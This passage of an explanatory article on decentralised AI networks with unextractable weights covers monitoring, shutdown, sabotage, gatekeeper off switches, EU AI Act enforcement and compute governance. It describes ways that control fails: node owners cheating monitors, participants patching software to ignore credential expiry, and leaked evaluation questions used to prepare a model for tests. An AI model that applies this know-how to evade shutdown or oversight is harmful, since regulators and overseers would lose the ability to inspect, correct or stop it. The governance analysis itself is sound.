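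Long also expects less of a race between developers, because a crowd's pooled computing power would exceed any single company's and developers would gain more by cooperating than by competing. So far, the computing power that crowds have pooled has been tiny by comparison. Long accepts that companies could join with their own data centres and that larger contributors would have more influence, so a rich company might buy a large say in the model.

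### Testing and examining the model

The next table compares an unextractable model, assuming its weights stay secret, with a closed commercial model and one whose weights anyone can download.

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model | Unextractable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test its behaviour | Anyone with access | Anyone, in private | Anyone with a pass, though node owners may see the questions |
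| Examine its internal workings | Company staff and people they admit | Anyone | Node owners, each for their own stage |
| Fix a dangerous flaw | The company replaces the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain | Participants have to agree, and then everyone gets the fix |
| Shut it down | The company | Nobody can stop every copy | Participants acting together, or a gatekeeper if there is one |
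| Recall copies | Possible unless someone has stolen one | Impossible | No complete copies to recall, but pieces remain on many disks |

Testing from outside is the easiest task, because a customer can send questions to an open-weight, closed or unextractable model. Tests of an open-weight model stay valid as long as people use the same file, and anyone can confirm that two files are identical. An unextractable model's weights change with every new transform, even though its answers do not, so a user can't compare files to confirm that the network is still serving the model an evaluator tested. Users of closed models can't check this either, but they know which company is responsible.

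Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents some content controls and some safety evaluations, such as checking activations for unwanted correlations. They say the method could also help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown or a forensic investigation. As a remedy, they suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and that the network continuously publish test results. They did not build or test such a system.

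Some monitoring looks feasible, because each node can read the activations in its own stage. A common tool is a probe, a list of numbers that turns an activation into a score for some property, such as whether a request concerns weapons. If the activation is (1, 3) and the probe is (2, 1), the score is 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. After the first change of transform in the earlier example, the same activation becomes (−3, 1), and the old probe gives −5. To get 5 again, the node has to replace the probe with (−1, 2), which it can work out because it receives the transform at each change.

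The people running such a monitor would be the same strangers the network doesn't trust with the weights. Comparing scores from several replicas of a stage would expose one dishonest node, but not cheating by most of the stage's owners. Some methods trace a behaviour through all the layers at once, so an auditor using them would need access to every stage at the same time and could then copy the model.

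### Fixing a flaw

A company can replace a faulty closed model overnight, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) cites a review of open-weight risks which concludes that none of the usual safety tools for closed models, such as filters and central monitoring, work reliably once the weights are public.

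An unextractable model falls between the two. Once the participants install a fix, all customers get it, because nobody else is running the old version. But the participants have to agree first, and they lose money if the fix makes the model less useful. Retraining also needs computers from the people who voted on it. A network could let a small committee make urgent changes, but the committee would then have much of the power that a company would have.

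### How a network could die

The model stops working if any one stage loses all its replicas. Suppose each node independently leaves with probability q before anyone can replace it. With S stages and R replicas per stage, the chance that at least one stage loses all its nodes is 1 − (1 − q^R)^S. The table gives this chance for a model with 20 stages.

| Share of nodes that leave at once | 10 replicas per stage | 100 replicas per stage |
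|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | Practically zero |
| 70% | 44% | Practically zero |
| 90% | Practically certain | 0.05% |
| 95% | Practically certain | 11% |
| 98% | Practically certain | 94% |

A voluntary shutdown of the larger network would therefore fail if even a tenth of the owners refused. Those who refused might also have more reason to stay as others left. If the network divided $10 million a month among 2,000 nodes, each would earn $5,000. With 200 nodes left, each could earn up to $50,000, though the service would be slower and some customers would leave.

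An authority that knew which nodes held stage 12 would need to remove only those nodes, which make up 5% of the network in either case. The central directory in Pluralis's newer design records every node's address and stage, so whoever controls it can identify them. A network that hid this information to hinder thieves would also make the authority's job harder. The authority would also have to act quickly, because a replacement node can copy the stage as long as one replica is still online.

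Former participants may still have a stage on disk after it disappears from the network. Ending the model permanently therefore means deleting every saved copy of at least one stage, including those belonging to people who left months ago. Transforms would make this easier, because an old copy of stage 12 would not fit the current copies of its neighbours. Anyone reviving the model from copies saved at different times would have to repair the joins or train a new stage 12.

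The measures that protect a network from accidents therefore make it harder to shut down deliberately. A network with few replicas and no checkpoints would be easier to shut down, but a failure at one cloud provider could destroy a model that took months to train.

Long also considers stopping a training run by sabotage, which might work if the network only spot-checks the work. Participants would put down a deposit and lose it if a check found a false gradient. Suppose the deposit is $100 and the network checks one gradient in twenty. Someone who sent 10,000 false gradients under a series of names would lose about 500 deposits, or $50,000. An ordinary saboteur gains nothing from this, but a government might think it cheap. (The figures are invented.)

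Submitting false gradients to stop training would fail if the network could check every gradient with little computation, and Long thinks that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left. Participants could also return to a checkpoint from before the attack. False gradients would have no effect on a finished model, because its weights are no longer being updated. Relying on sabotage would also leave the network open to every other saboteur.

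### A gatekeeper as an off switch

A gatekeeper that issues credentials could stop the network in a more orderly way. In Pluralis-8B, the Authorizer had this role. If it had stopped renewing credentials, nodes would presumably have dropped out as their credentials expired.

However, the nodes themselves check one another's credentials. Participants who together held every stage could alter their software to ignore the expiry date and continue. Pluralis's contributors could not have done this, because they lacked the first and last stages. Withholding part of the model is therefore a stronger off switch than withholding permission, at least until someone rebuilds the missing part.

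Either switch restores the control that protocol learning was meant to remove, and a hacker or a hostile government could take over the switch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* noted in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, and the public runs since then have still depended on their operators. The no-off problem is still a prediction about systems that developers hope to build.

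A network could share the switch by using Shamir's scheme to divide the gatekeeper's signing key among nine organisations, so that any six could renew credentials. If four refused, the network would stop. A lower threshold would make the model harder to stop, and a higher one would let a smaller group shut it down for its own purposes. Everyone would still have to trust the nine organisations.

Open-weight models are not necessarily easier to stop than protocol models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* argues that open-weight models are easier to stop because running one at scale takes expensive computers, usually in large data centres where governments can intervene. But Hu and Rong point out that a compressed model with 27 billion weights can run on a small desktop computer. An authority trying to eliminate an open-weight model would have to find every copy, whereas an unextractable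 model exists in only one network. Long's no-off problem is most worrying when protocol models are compared with closed models, which one company can switch off.

### Who answers for the model in Europe

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *Article 3* defines a model's provider as the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Selling online access to a model counts as placing it on the market, so a network cannot avoid the rules by keeping its weights secret.

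The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover models that several people or organisations develop together. The provider is usually the group's coordinator but may be the group itself, depending on the case. Pluralis would probably count as the coordinator of its runs, since it launched them, hosted their services and admitted the nodes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

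It is less clear who must give regulators access to a model when its network no longer depends on its founder. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, if a provider has no legal personality, the people whom the law or its own statutes authorise to represent it must give the European Commission access to the model. A group of anonymous shareholders might have no statutes and no representatives.

Providers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that the representative's duties go beyond receiving mail. A developer can instead clearly exclude European use. According to another law firm, Weil, an organisation that then builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the provider. A network would have trouble enforcing such an exclusion if people could trade its passes.

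According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Pluralis-8B took about a third of that, and the other public pipeline runs took less. The law also excludes models that developers use only for research before they sell them. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations, about 325 times Pluralis-8B's total. The Commission can also designate smaller models. So the runs to date don't show how these rules would work for an unextractable model.

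Some open-source models are exempt from part of the paperwork, but only if their weights are public and people can use and alter them without paying. A protocol model meets neither condition. Its providers would have to document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, which should be fairly easy when the code and data are public.

### Inspection and recall under the AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the preferred first step. If those fail, the Commission can demand information or access, require changes to a model, or impose fines. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is well above what Pluralis raised in its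 first funding round.

The rules on access conflict most directly with hidden weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and modify the model's state while it runs. Providers must ensure that no technical constraint seriously hinders an appropriate evaluation. A design that makes the weights impossible to collect is such a constraint whenever an evaluation needs them.

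The Commission might not need the weights, because it has to request access that suits its purpose, and querying the model through the network may be enough. If it did need them, the provider could give evaluators one node in every stage. The evaluators would then hold the whole model, and contributors would have to trust them to keep it secret. If the provider managed to collect the weights for the evaluators, it would have shown that the model could be extracted.

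The Commission can also tell a provider to switch off any logging that might reveal what the evaluators are testing. A company can do this on its own servers, but a network can't stop strangers from recording the activations that pass through their nodes. In a pipeline that uses Subspace Networks, the node owners would see the actual test questions and could pass them on to anyone who wanted to prepare the model for the test.

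*Article 93*, on the European Commission's website, allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can also block a model from the market temporarily before it opens formal proceedings. The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, the finished products that contain models. For those products, a recall means getting them back, taking them out of service or disabling them. A coordinator with an off switch could comply. A coordinator without one could close its website and stop selling passes in Europe, but node owners elsewhere could keep the model running. An order to leave the European market also wouldn't require the coordinator to destroy the model.

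The Commission may not have enough staff to pursue a scattered network. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found its projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Rules built into the network

Hu and Rong distinguish two problems for the European rules. There is an accountability gap when nobody can find a person responsible for a system, and an incapacitation gap when the authorities can find and punish someone but the system keeps running. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the software kept running.

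Tornado Cash is an imperfect comparison for a protocol model because it is a small program that runs as long as Ethereum does, whereas a large model needs many graphics cards, a lot of electricity and constant traffic between nodes. Hu and Rong also report that sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash because the businesses that connected people to it complied. Authorities could put similar pressure on the cloud companies, payment services and websites that a protocol model depends on, even if they couldn't reach every node.

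Hu and Rong propose building the rules into the network's own software, so that forbidden actions fail instead of being punished later. They describe two draft standards for AI agents on Ethereum. One would keep registers of agents' identities and reputations, and agents could not find an unregistered agent. The other would hold the payment for a job until an evaluator confirmed the work. A protocol model could use the second idea by withholding the nodes' income until an agreed evaluator had approved the latest safety tests. Owners would then have a financial reason to stop when the evaluator objected.

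Such a rule would bind only the people who used that payment system. Participants who held all the stages could set up another one without the evaluator, and Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents could move to more permissive blockchains in the same way. They think this is still easier to handle than anonymous operators, since fewer people build the underlying systems and the authorities can identify them.

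Critics of regulation through software reply that someone still has to make those builders comply, so the approach needs ordinary institutions behind it. Hu and Rong agree, and add that the designers could gain great power without democratic approval. They want ways to challenge and revise the rules, such as upgrade procedures and expiry dates, but blockchain rules are often hard to change. Token voting tends to favour wealthy holders, and few people take part. If votes in Pluralis-8B had been allocated by computing power, Pluralis alone would probably have had nearly half.

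### Finding the computers

Governments could instead monitor the hardware. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends that owners register processor clusters above a certain speed or memory size, with help from chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that is not enough, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or give the task to intelligence agencies. The paper warns that smaller limits would make monitoring more intrusive and that skilled developers might disguise their traffic.

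Memory limits should work better against data parallelism, in which every site must hold the whole model, than against pipelines. Pluralis-8B's contributors, for example, needed only 24 gigabytes of graphics memory each. But pipeline nodes exchange activations for every batch, which could make their traffic easier to spot than the traffic of sites that synchronise about every half hour.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a calculation that a developer could have divided the training of BLOOM into 58 pieces of 10²² operations each to stay below a reporting threshold. It also discusses the sceptical view that governments could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs within a decade. Hiding a training run would suit a developer working with a few trusted partners. A network that recruits strangers has to advertise, so governments could find it easily, but to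 stop it they would still have to make computer owners in many countries disconnect.
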